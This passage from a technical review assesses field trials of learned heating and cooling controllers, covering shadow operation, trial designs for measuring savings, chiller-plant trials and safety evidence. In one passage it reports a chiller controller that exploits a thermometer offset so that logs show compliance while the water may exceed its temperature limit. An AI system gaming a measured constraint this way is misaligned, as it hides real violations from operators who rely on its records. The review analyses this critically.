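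This test and the data-centre trial both show that data from a conventional controller can be enough to train a learned controller that works on real equipment. But the laboratory was a favourable setting, because it normally has no residents who open windows or adjust thermostats, and a heated floor responds so slowly that a short delay does little harm.

### From a simulator into offices and a house

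Researchers in Zurich and Turin have moved pre-trained controllers directly from simulation into real offices. Silvestri and colleagues trained one on a simple heat-balance model that they had calibrated with data from a 22.94 m² office in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Water circulating through the ceiling cools the office. The controller used indoor and outdoor temperature, sunshine and occupancy readings to adjust the water supply valve and keep the room between 22 and 24 °C with as little energy as possible. It controlled the cooling during July and August 2023.

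In simulation, the RL controller used 15 to 50 per cent less energy than three rule-based controllers and reduced temperature violations by 25 per cent. It used 29 per cent more energy than an idealised MPC for similar temperature control. In the real office, the team compared it with the best of the three rule-based controllers, adjusting each day's results for outdoor temperature and sunshine. Temperature control was 68 per cent better, and energy use did not rise. Silvestri and colleagues do not claim that energy use fell, so the savings seen in simulation did not clearly appear. The office also had mechanical ventilation and a second heating and cooling system outside the controller's command, which could have helped or hindered it.

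Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, moved a controller between two neighbouring offices in the same building during the heating season. They trained it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the first office, and let it keep learning while it ran that office's heating. They then transferred it to the second office by combining imitation with further learning in operation. The second office had a façade with adjustable shading and a target temperature range of 23 to 25 °C, compared with 21 to 23 °C in the first.

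In the second office, the transferred controller used 6 to 40 per cent less energy than a rule-based controller, a PI controller and an RL controller without prior training, and it controlled temperature 30 to 50 per cent better. The team tested those alternatives in digital twins, not in the real office, so the reported savings depend on the accuracy of the twins. An error of 6 per cent in the simulated energy use could erase the smallest saving. The stronger finding is that a controller trained for one room could run the heating in another without training in a simulator of the second room.

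The heat-pump study in Madrid also reached live control of an occupied building, but it did not compare the RL controller with a conventional one. The RL controller ran the heating for 13 days with only minor violations of the comfort limits. Manjavacas and colleagues explain that the floor stores heat for so long that switching between controllers would have biased the results and might have made the residents uncomfortable. They state that their simulations had already established savings over conventional control, but the simulation results in the paper only compare four RL algorithms with one another.

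Without a comparison, it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed. The controller kept the water at around 34 °C, and most valves stayed open most of the time. A fixed setting, such as the constant 35 °C used in the team's pilot study, might have done about as well in mild spring weather.

Because the trial ran in spring, it also did not test a weakness found in simulation, where one bedroom fell as much as 2 °C below its comfort limit during the coldest months. Live tests should be timed to cover weaknesses that appear in simulation, and the team plans longer trials in future heating seasons.

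### The hotel shadow trial

The hotel controller has stayed in shadow operation and has never commanded a valve in either hotel. Since 19 September 2026, a fixed version of it, trained on the project's surrogate model, has produced advice for 104 units in the first hotel. Ali and colleagues checked two independent software blocks on its commands and found no commands from the controller in the building's records. The controller took less than 0.2 seconds to make a complete decision for the 95 units then sending data, far less than the five-minute interval between decisions.

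The training log did not record fan status, and the fans were treated as always running. The live data showed that they were off in 23 per cent of readings. With the fan off, little air passes over the coil, so opening the valve hardly cools the room. If a program treats the fan as running, these readings make the valve seem less effective than it is. If the fans were off equally often in the training log, a simple model fitted to it would underestimate the valve's effect by roughly a quarter.

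The energy meter still needs repair. The missing readings could affect the controller's advice as well as its score, because energy use is one of the policy's 21 inputs.

The controller's advice looked partly sensible. It generally proposed a more open valve in a warmer room, with a correlation of 0.55. But for fan-coil units that measure only the room temperature, a type absent from its training, it tended to jump between extreme valve positions. The safety envelope would slow these jumps but not prevent them, so in live operation the valves could move back and forth for much of the day. Shadow operation revealed this problem before the controller moved any valves.

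Ali and colleagues distinguish five levels of evidence:

| Level | Test | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paired runs in a simulator from the same starting points | The surrogate model |
| 2 | Scores on days held back from training | How the policy relates to the log |
| 3 | Shadow operation | The controller's advice |
| 4 | Active pilot with real valves | Comfort and energy outcomes |
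| 5 | Comparison with a certified energy baseline | Savings |

For the second level, the project has four checks that need no model of the building. One measures how far the policy's valve positions are from the incumbent's. It records the median and 90th-percentile gaps, the share of cases within ten percentage points, and how often the policy outputs an extreme position. A small gap suggests that the policy will behave much like the incumbent, which also limits how much the policy can improve on it.

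Another check compares the policy's value estimates with the rewards that followed in the log. It uses the incumbent's actions, since only their results are known. If the average error exceeds 5, the team discards all scores that depend on the estimates. With the project's discount factor, an error of 5 corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the reward at every step. The third check is fitted Q evaluation, which the team uses only to judge whether a candidate is probably better or worse.

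The last check counts how many of the policy's departures from the incumbent go in the physically correct direction, considering only departures of at least five percentage points. In a room that is too warm, for example, the cooling valve should open further. Leaving out smaller departures prevents the score from depending on how closely the policy copies the incumbent. However, the check does not measure whether a departure is the right size. The stronger controller for the cooled room always opens the valve further than the incumbent when the room is too warm, so it would get a perfect score even though its temperature swings grow when there is a ten-minute delay.

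The team set separate targets in advance for the second version of the controller, which learns each night. Over four weeks, its median distance from the first version must be no more than five percentage points, and it must output extreme positions less than 10 per cent of the time. Its value-estimate error must fall, the direction score must not drop below its first-week level, and the software must produce no errors. Ali and colleagues have not published interim results. The distance target compares the new version with the first, which has itself never controlled a valve, so meeting it would show that the two versions are consistent but would show little about how well either would control a room.

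Ali and colleagues claim that a sixty-day replay of recorded data establishes that the controller is fit to take control. Their own evidence levels do not support this, because replay belongs to the second level, which describes only how a policy relates to the log. The version without the later corrections failed the replay, and results for the corrected version are still pending.

The rules for moving a unit from shadow to active operation are also lenient. A unit can qualify after five hours if its predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40 per cent, or an operator can promote it directly. Those five hours may not include a night, a hot afternoon or a change of guests. An active unit returns to shadow only at the watchdog's 60 per cent threshold. The gap between the two thresholds prevents a unit from switching back and forth, but a unit promoted at 39 per cent could rise to 59 per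 cent and remain active. As a further safeguard, the system sends commands only to units that a separate register lists as live.

The shadow trial showed that, before an active pilot, the team needs to retrain the controller with the real fan status, repair the energy meter, and either correct the erratic advice or exclude the units that receive it.

### Why shadow operation cannot measure savings or stability

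It is tempting to estimate savings by comparing the controller's advice with the incumbent's commands. Suppose a new controller for the cooled room uses the rule *u* = 10*x*, half as strong as the incumbent's. In shadow, the incumbent keeps the room 0.6 °C above its setpoint with the valve 12 per cent open. The new controller recommends 6 per cent, which looks like a saving of half. If it took over, the room would warm up and it would have to open the valve further:

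$$x_{next}=0.9x-0.02(10x)+0.3=0.7x+0.3$$

The error would settle at 1.0 °C with the valve 10 per cent open. Valve opening would fall by only a sixth, and the room would be warmer.

The comparison can also make a controller look more wasteful than it would be in use. In shadow operation, the stronger controller, *u* = 40*x*, recommends 24 per cent, twice the incumbent's setting. If it were in control and there were no delays, it would settle at about 13 per cent, because the extra cooling would soon reduce the temperature error.

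Instability is just as hard to see in a shadow trial, because the swings develop only when the controller's late commands change the temperature it reads. While the incumbent holds the room at a steady 0.6 °C above its setpoint, the stronger controller gives the same steady advice of 24 per cent, whatever the delay, so a longer trial would not help. An analyst can feed the advice into a model of the building to estimate what would have happened, but that is another simulation, with the same uncertainty about the valve's effect.

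### Operator-approved advice

As an intermediate step, staff can approve the controller's proposals before they take effect. This suits setpoints that change a few times a day, but not the hotel's valves.

Engineers can make a learned policy's advice easier to judge by turning the policy into a timetable. In the method that Goldfeder and colleagues examine, engineers train a controller in a simulator under the coming week's weather forecast, record its commands, average them over fixed periods and give the building a table of setpoints and times. Staff can read the whole table in advance. Because the timetable does not react to sensor readings, the learned part of the system cannot create the kind of swings seen in the cooled room. The ordinary lower-level loops still hold the setpoints.

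In simulation, simplifying the policy to a timetable with periods of two, four or eight hours barely lowered its score. Even constant settings for a whole week beat the baseline schedule, which suggests that the baseline was poor. But the researchers built each timetable from the controller's behaviour in the same two weeks they used for testing, so the timetable already suited the weather. A real timetable would depend on a forecast, and the researchers leave the effect of forecast errors to later work.

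Approved commands produce real evidence because the building responds to them. Engineers should predict each response beforehand and compare it with the result. Refusals are also informative if staff record their reasons. At the Berkeley office, for instance, an operator who knew about the nearby wildfire could have refused a plan to draw in outdoor air. If staff approve only familiar proposals, however, the trial will provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones, for which the log was already weakest.

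### Control of a few units

Letting the learned controller operate only a few units closes the loop in the real building for the first time while limiting the possible harm. The operator of the data centre in China began this way.

Conventionally controlled units can mask a learned controller's mistakes at this stage. Suppose ten identical units cool a server room and a learned controller runs four of them. If it cuts their cooling by a quarter, the room loses the equivalent of one unit's output, which the other six can replace by each increasing their output by about 17 per cent. The room temperature stays the same, and the learned units appear to save energy. If the controller later runs all ten units and makes the same cut, nothing replaces the missing cooling. Engineers should therefore monitor the output of the conventionally controlled units as well as the room temperature.

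In a hotel, each fan-coil unit mainly affects its own room, so neighbouring units can compensate less and a small trial is more informative about comfort. Engineers can assign learned control to randomly chosen rooms and compare them with conventionally controlled rooms on the same days, which removes most differences in weather. A trial in a few rooms still cannot test whether the chillers would meet the demand if every unit opened its valve at once.

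Ali and colleagues instead plan to alternate controllers daily. This can work where the effects of one day's control fade quickly. In the cooled room, a command has almost no effect after three hours, so analysts would need to leave out only the first hours of each day. But in a house with underfloor heating, the floor may carry much of one day's heat into the next.

Energy savings take longer to detect than comfort problems. Using data from the second hotel's energy meter, Ali and colleagues estimate that four weeks would be enough to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its size, a range of 5 to 15 per cent, at 68 per cent confidence. At the more usual 95 per cent confidence, the range would be about zero to 20 per cent. They estimate that measuring a 5 per cent saving with the same relative precision would take about four months.

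These figures apply when the learned controller affects the whole building. If it saves 10 per cent on a tenth of the building's load, the main meter shows a saving of only 1 per cent. The measurement time needed grows with the inverse square of the saving, so four weeks becomes about 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. A small pilot therefore needs energy meters on the individual units.

Rare failures need even more caution. If ten independent rooms run for 30 days without a serious event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the event rate is about one per 100 room-days. At that rate, a hotel with 104 units under learned control could have about one serious event a day. The pilot can justify expansion, but the frost thermostats, temperature alarms and other independent protection must stay in place as rooms are added.

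## Field trials and what they have measured

A field trial measures how much energy a building used under a learned controller and how warm it stayed. It cannot measure what the existing controller would have done in the same hours, because only one controller can operate a valve at a time. Every reported saving is therefore the difference between measured energy use and an estimate of what the existing controller would have used. The ideal comparison, as Khabbazi and colleagues note, would use two identical buildings side by side, or one building inside a chamber that can repeat the same weather, but hardly any researchers have either.

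### Four ways to supply the missing comparison

In a before-and-after design, the incumbent runs the building for a baseline period and the learned controller then takes over. Analysts fit a model to the baseline period and use it to predict what the incumbent would have consumed later. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, describe a common form of this model:

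$$f(\theta)=b+\alpha_h\max(0,\theta_h-\theta)+\alpha_c\max(0,\theta-\theta_c)$$

Here *θ* is the day's average outdoor temperature and *b* is the daily energy use that doesn't depend on the weather. The building uses *α_h* more for each degree below a heating threshold *θ_h*, and *α_c* more for each degree above a cooling threshold *θ_c*. The saving is the predicted use minus the measured use, added up over the trial. For example, if a building uses 100 kWh a day plus 10 kWh for each degree below 15 °C, the model predicts 200 kWh on a 5 °C day, and a meter reading of 180 kWh counts as a saving of 20 kWh. The calculation would give the same saving if the controller had no effect and energy use fell because a tenant moved out.

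In an alternating design, the two controllers take turns, for example daily. Strict daily alternation also balances the days of the week, because the controller that runs this Monday will be off next Monday. A randomised design sets the order by coin toss, which prevents the schedule from coinciding with another cycle in the building. It also allows a simple statistical test. If a coin toss determines which controller runs first in each of ten pairs of days, and the two are equally good, the learned controller has a 1 in 1,024 chance of using less energy in all ten pairs.

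A matched design runs the controllers at the same time in two similar buildings. If one building always uses 10 per cent less energy than the other, its controller will seem to save 10 per cent. Swapping the controllers halfway through the trial removes the effect of this constant difference.

| Design | Weather | Occupancy | Heat stored in the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Differs, so a model must adjust for it | Later changes look like savings or losses | Matters little in a long trial |
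| Alternating periods | Similar for both controllers | Similar, unless it follows the same rhythm | Passes to the other controller at every switch |
| Randomised periods | Similar on average over many periods | Similar on average over many periods | Passes to the other controller at every switch |
| Matched buildings | The same | Differs between buildings | Stays in each building until a swap |

Stored heat can make a controller appear to save energy when it doesn't. Suppose a learned controller and the incumbent alternate daily in a house that is 20 °C warmer than the outdoor air and has the 40-hour time constant (*RC*) used in an earlier example. With the heating off, the house cools by about half a degree an hour. If the learned controller switches the heating off for the last two hours of each of its days, the house is about 1 °C cooler at the handover, and the incumbent has to replace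 the missing heat. The meter records about 22 hours' worth of heating on the learned controller's days and 26 on the incumbent's, an apparent saving of 15 per cent, although total consumption has hardly changed.

Analysts can exclude the first two hours after each handover. But if the incumbent controller reheats the house within that time, they discard the reheating and keep the two hours without heating, so they still find a false saving of about 9 per cent. Longer periods between handovers work better for a heavy building.

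### What 206 field tests show

The most complete evidence comes from a review of 104 papers and 206 tests, led by Khabbazi and colleagues at Purdue University. 183 of the tests used model predictive control (MPC) and only 23 used reinforcement learning, so the review's averages mostly describe MPC. The averages weight each test by its length, so a 50-day test counts ten times as much as a 5-day one.

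The reviewers asked whether the way researchers set up a trial affected the saving they reported.

| Comparison | Average saving | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, commercial: part of building / whole building | 27% / 13% | Significant (*p* = 0.004) |
| Cost, commercial: part of building / whole building | 26% / 12% | Too few tests |
| Energy, residential: part of building / whole building | 25% / 23% | None reported |
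| Cost, residential: part of building / whole building | 22% / 17% | None reported |
| Cost, residential: under a week / a week or longer | 57% / 22% | None reported |

Reported savings were also higher when researchers compared the real building with a simulation of the incumbent controller instead of with measurements, but there were too few simulated comparisons to test that difference.

Only the commercial energy gap is therefore supported by a significance test. If part-building and whole-building trials had the same distribution of savings, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. The test treats the trials as independent, but many papers contributed several trials, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than this figure suggests. The test also doesn't identify the cause of the difference. Khabbazi and colleagues offer explanations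 for all three patterns and label them conjectures.

The review suggests that heat flow between rooms may inflate the savings measured in trials that control only part of a building. If a learned controller lets one office cool down, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heating then uses more energy. Researchers who meter only the cooler office miss that extra energy. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the review, 46 described systems that did not control a whole building, and none of those 46 accounted for this heat flow.

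Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, have since worked out the size of the error. They assume that the neighbouring rooms stay at their usual temperature and that cost rises in proportion to heat. With slowly changing energy prices that are the same throughout the building,

$$\frac{\text{overstatement}}{\text{true saving}}=\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

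where *α*₁₂ is the heat that flows between the controlled zone and its neighbours for each degree of difference, and *α*₁₀ is the same quantity between the controlled zone and the outdoors. The logic is that a cooler room saves the building only the heat that no longer escapes outdoors. A room with no outside surface saves nothing at all, however good its own meter readings look.

Their simulated example covers five cold days in Indiana, in a building where the controlled zone takes up a quarter of the space. The zone's heating cost fell from \$10.17 to \$8.34, an apparent saving of \$1.83, or 18 per cent. But the rest of the building cost \$1.21 more to heat, so the true saving was \$0.62. The formula predicts an overstatement of 200 per cent for this building, and the simulation gave 195 per cent. This makes the conjecture much more credible, but nobody has yet shown how much of the gap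 between 27 and 13 per cent it explains.

Khabbazi and colleagues suspect stored heat as the reason that short tests report larger savings. In a simple house, the false saving from leaving the structure cooler at the end of a test is roughly

$$\frac{RC}{\tau}\times\frac{\text{drop in the structure's temperature}}{\text{indoor minus outdoor temperature}}$$

where *τ* is the length of the test. For the house with the 40-hour time constant, a drop of 1 °C adds 8 per cent to a one-day result but only 1 per cent to a week's. With a 200-hour time constant, it adds 14 per cent to a three-day result. Stored heat can thus matter a great deal in short tests, but a drop of one degree would not account for most of the distance between 57 and 22 per cent. Selective publication could contribute too, since researchers can easily leave a disappointing three-day test out of a paper.

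The reviewers point out that the building models used in simulated comparisons often have errors as large as the 10 to 20 per cent that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also tune these models by hand, and may unconsciously prefer a version that makes the existing controller look wasteful. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* had raised the same suspicion in 2024.

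The reviewers then removed tests with simulated comparisons, tests of small parts of buildings and tests shorter than a week. This left 53 tests from 30 papers, so they judge that 71 per cent of papers used protocols that may give misleading results, though those papers aren't necessarily wrong. The reviewers also dropped 16 tests because of incomplete reporting, and excluded whole buildings smaller than 100 m² because many were test chambers.

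| Average saving in the remaining tests | Residential | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 22% | 15% |
| Cost | 16% | 13% |

Individual energy results ranged from a loss of 0.4 per cent to a saving of 60.4 per cent, but only 9 per cent of the papers gave a confidence interval. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* set out ways to test whether differences in energy use and comfort between two controllers are statistically significant as early as 2012.

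The filters also do not address how well the existing controller worked. According to *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024), a saving depends as much on the benchmark controller as on the new one, and researchers should repair and retune the existing controls before a trial starts. Otherwise, the learned controller gets credit for fixing a badly chosen schedule.

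Only 13 of the 104 papers mention the cost of installing or maintaining the new controller. One team needed 190 engineer-days to set up MPC in a house, including 40 days of work that would have to be repeated for each additional house. Another team needed 239 person-days for a commercial building.

### How long a trial must run

The length of a before-and-after trial depends on how well the baseline model predicts daily energy use. Analysts commonly express its error as the CV(RMSE), which RMI (2017), an American energy research organisation, defines as the typical error divided by average energy use. The usual formula is equation 4-7 of Guideline 14, in which ASHRAE (2024), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, has since corrected two misprints. In the form that Ali and colleagues use for the hotel project, it is

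$$U=\frac{1.26\,t\,CV}{F}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n'}\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)\frac{1}{m}},\qquad n'=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

*U* is the uncertainty as a fraction of the saving, *F* is the saving as a fraction of energy use, *n* is the number of baseline days and *m* is the number of trial days. The value of *t* is 1 for 68 per cent confidence and 1.96 for 95 per cent. The factor 1.26 approximates the result of a longer calculation.

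The autocorrelation *ρ* measures how closely one day's error resembles the next day's. If a conference fills the hotel for a week, the model's predictions will be too low on all seven days, so those days contain less information than seven independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.70, the hotel's 365 baseline days contain only as much information as 365 × 0.3/1.7, or about 64, independent days.

The hotel team's estimate that four weeks would be enough to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its size comes from this formula, with *F* at 0.10, *U* at 0.5 and a model error of 8.6 per cent. Rearranging it gives

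$$m=\left(\frac{1.26\times 0.086\,t}{0.10\times 0.5}\right)^2\times\frac{365}{64.4}\times\left(1+\frac{2}{365}\right)\approx 26.8\,t^2$$

The trial takes about 27 days at 68 per cent confidence and 103 days at 95 per cent. Without autocorrelation, 18 days would be enough at 95 per cent. Some versions of the formula, including the one in the online notes *uncertainty excerpts*, use *n′* instead of *n* in the last bracket, which lengthens the 103-day trial to 105 days.

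Model error matters even more, because the required trial length grows with the square of the error. The 8.6 per cent error is the lowest that Ali and colleagues report for the deployed baseline across three held-out periods. At the highest, 13.1 per cent, the trial would need about 240 days instead of 103. LBNL (2019), the Berkeley laboratory's guidance on savings claims, suggests accepting baseline models with errors of up to 25 per cent. At that limit, the same trial would take nearly two and a half years.

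The formula accounts for random error but not bias. When Ali and colleagues checked their hotel model on a separate 43-day period, its total was off by 7.85 per cent because the hotel had begun to use more energy in comparable weather. An error of that size could mask most of a real 10 per cent saving or account for most of an apparent one, and a longer trial would not remove it.

Even the random part may be larger than the formula gives. Gondian and Thiery cite a study by Touzani and colleagues on data from 537 commercial buildings, in which the best method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 71 per cent of the time. The buildings may have changed between the two periods, which would make the intervals look worse than they are. To rule out such changes, Gondian and Thiery simulated thousands of French homes and found that a method that explicitly models the autocorrelation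 gave consistent intervals.

Alternating the controllers could shorten a trial, because a busy week then raises energy use under both and most of the error cancels when analysts subtract one from the other. If each day's error at the hotel fades steadily over the following days and no stored heat carries over, switching controllers every day for about two weeks would give the same precision as 103 days of before-and-after testing. A trial may still need months to cover enough weather.

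### The DeepMind, Google and Trane trials

Luo and colleagues ran two live chiller-plant trials of three months each, alternating daily between the learned controller and the existing one. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing one at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

The team's neural networks could predict well while making no use of the commands, so before installing a model the team tested its response to changed commands against a few dozen expected relationships. For example, records from the plant showed that two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. They combined the results of these tests as

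$$\text{score}=\text{average of }\frac{|\text{predicted change}-\text{expected change}|}{\text{normal size of the change}}$$

The team began using this score, rather than prediction error, as the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model. To improve the score, they cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, keeping those unlikely to be confounders. This sometimes increased prediction error, which they accepted in return for a model that responded correctly to commands.

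Some effects were still missing, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps changes total energy use. The team then trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation. At these two plants, this small but varied dataset was more useful than the incumbent's log, which was about ten times as large but uniform. The team suspects that the incumbent's fixed operating patterns had made it impossible to separate the pumps' effect from everything else.

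Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of commands. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded a combination if the average of the ten predictions plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. For example, an average predicted peak water temperature of 44.2 °F with a standard deviation of 1.0 °F would exceed a 45 °F limit. The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5 per cent of decisions, it tried a promising combination on which they disagreed, which kept the data varied.

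A further 59 constraints applied to the commands themselves, and the software could guarantee those. It could not guarantee the 24 limits on measurements, because meeting them depended on accurate predictions. The learned controller stayed within those limits most of the time, about as often as the incumbent controller.

Writing the constraints was difficult because the facility managers had never had to state them so precisely. They could recognise unacceptable situations but could not list them all in advance. When constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted command, it returned the plant to the incumbent. The incumbent sometimes did things that the constraints forbade the learned controller to do, and the team worked with Trane to relax those constraints. The team also left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules, because a chiller must not switch on and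 off more than once in two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead.

The plant's operators had to turn a switch before the learned controller could take over. Control returned automatically to the existing control system if a violation exceeded a set tolerance, and either the researchers or the operators could disengage the learned controller at any time.

For the energy comparison, the team excluded the two hours after each handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. They had tuned the existing controller before the trial, which made it a fairer baseline than a neglected plant would have been.

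This is one of the better designs in the field, but it leaves some uncertainty about the savings. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They compared hours with equal cooling load, which measures how efficiently the plant produced cooling but not any change the controller caused in the load. The software, the models and the plant's own control program all changed during the trials, so the savings came from a series of controllers rather than a single one. The measured saving rose over the months, which could be due to better models, software repairs or autumn weather.

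The controller saved most in cool weather and at light load. It saved least on hot days with a heavy load, because the equipment ran close to its capacity and there was less to optimise. A cooling failure would also do the most harm at those times.

One of the controller's energy savings depended on the accuracy of a sensor. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading in the pipe to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. This setting was correct if the pipe's thermometer was accurate, but if the chiller's was the accurate one, the controller was supplying water 2 °F above the limit while every record of the constraint would show compliance.

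Luo and colleagues conclude that no standard RL algorithm would have worked without substantial changes based on knowledge of the plant. They could not tell which of their changes mattered, because testing each one would have required a separate long trial. Much of the effort went into dealing with data problems, including stuck sensors and measurements in different units from the limits they were meant to satisfy. A checklist from the first site made this work much quicker at the second.

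### Newer trials

Later trials vary widely in how they supply the missing comparison.

| Trial | Comparison | Time under learned control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in Switzerland, RL, 2023 | Rule-based control, adjusted for weather | Two months | Temperature control 68% better, no increase in energy use |
| Nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, MPC, 2024 | Measured baseline | 2 to 24 days | From 30% more energy to 91% less |
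| Server rooms in China, RL, 2024 | Two-week blocks and earlier periods | Over 2,000 hours, mostly shared control | 14–21% less energy in cooling units |
| House in Indiana, MPC and RL, published 2025 | Ordinary control in an earlier winter | About a month each | MPC 18% (4 to 31), RL 21% (3 to 38) |
| House in Madrid, RL, 2026 | None | 13 days | Minor comfort violations, no measured saving |

The nine houses in the Purdue-led review show how unstable results from short trials in single homes can be. Mulayim and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence intervals for Indiana, given in brackets, are also wide, as the hotel calculation suggests they would be for trials of about a month. The benefit in the Swiss office was steadier temperature, which is missed when controllers are judged by energy alone, as they often are.

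These trials add to the small number of RL tests, but they do not establish how much RL saves compared with MPC. They differ in climate, equipment and existing controller, and three of the five each covered a single house or office.

### Recording evidence for safety as well as savings

A safety claim depends on the unusual periods that a savings analysis can leave out. Luo and colleagues, for example, dropped the two hours after each handover, which matter little for energy use but are when a faulty takeover would show up.

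| Record | Use in a savings claim | Use in a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures and other protected quantities | Check that average comfort was similar | Show the worst value in each critical space and how long it lasted |
| Periods in command | Assign energy use to a controller | Count every takeover, with its cause and the state of the building |
| Commands | Confirm which controller was acting | Compare what the controller proposed, what the envelope allowed and what the equipment did |
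| Weather, occupancy and load | Adjust energy use | Show which difficult conditions the trial included |
| Software and model versions | Identify what produced the saving | Link each event to the version that caused it |
| Alarms, complaints and manual changes | Explain unusual readings | Count the occasions on which something else had to prevent harm |

As the thermometer in the chilled-water pipe illustrates, the readings for a safety claim should come from sensors that the controller does not use.

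Analysts also need to decide which controller to attribute results to when a fallback takes over. If a trial schedules a learned controller for 30 days and the fallback replaces it on the three coldest nights, the remaining 27 days may show no violations at all, because every dangerous night is attributed to the fallback. Medical researchers avoid this problem by analysing patients according to the treatment they were assigned, even if they stopped taking it. A building trial can likewise attribute each day to the controller scheduled for it. This also gives a more realistic estimate of savings. If a controller saves 12 per cent when it runs but hands over on one day in five, the building saves about 10 per cent.

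A safety claim also needs a comparison. In one 31-day trial in the Purdue-led review, MPC kept the total current drawn by an all-electric house below 100 amperes. This result is useful, but without a benchmark it doesn't show that MPC was responsible, because the current might never have approached the limit that month. To credit the controller, one would need to know how often the ordinary controls would have exceeded 100 amperes in the same weather, or at least how often MPC had to reduce the heating to stay below it.

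Even complete records leave the rates of rare events uncertain. Because control alternated in the two chiller trials, the learned controller ran for about 90 days in total. If no serious event had occurred in those days, the bound from the section on hazards would rule out only rates above about one a month.

Good measurement is also expensive. One team in the Purdue-led review spent \$975 on hardware for its MPC system and another \$7,330 on instruments to verify the results, mostly for research purposes. Much of the evidence a safety claim requires costs less to collect, because the control software already handles the commands, takeovers and version numbers. A trial team only has to store them from the first day and keep the data from days when the trial went wrong.
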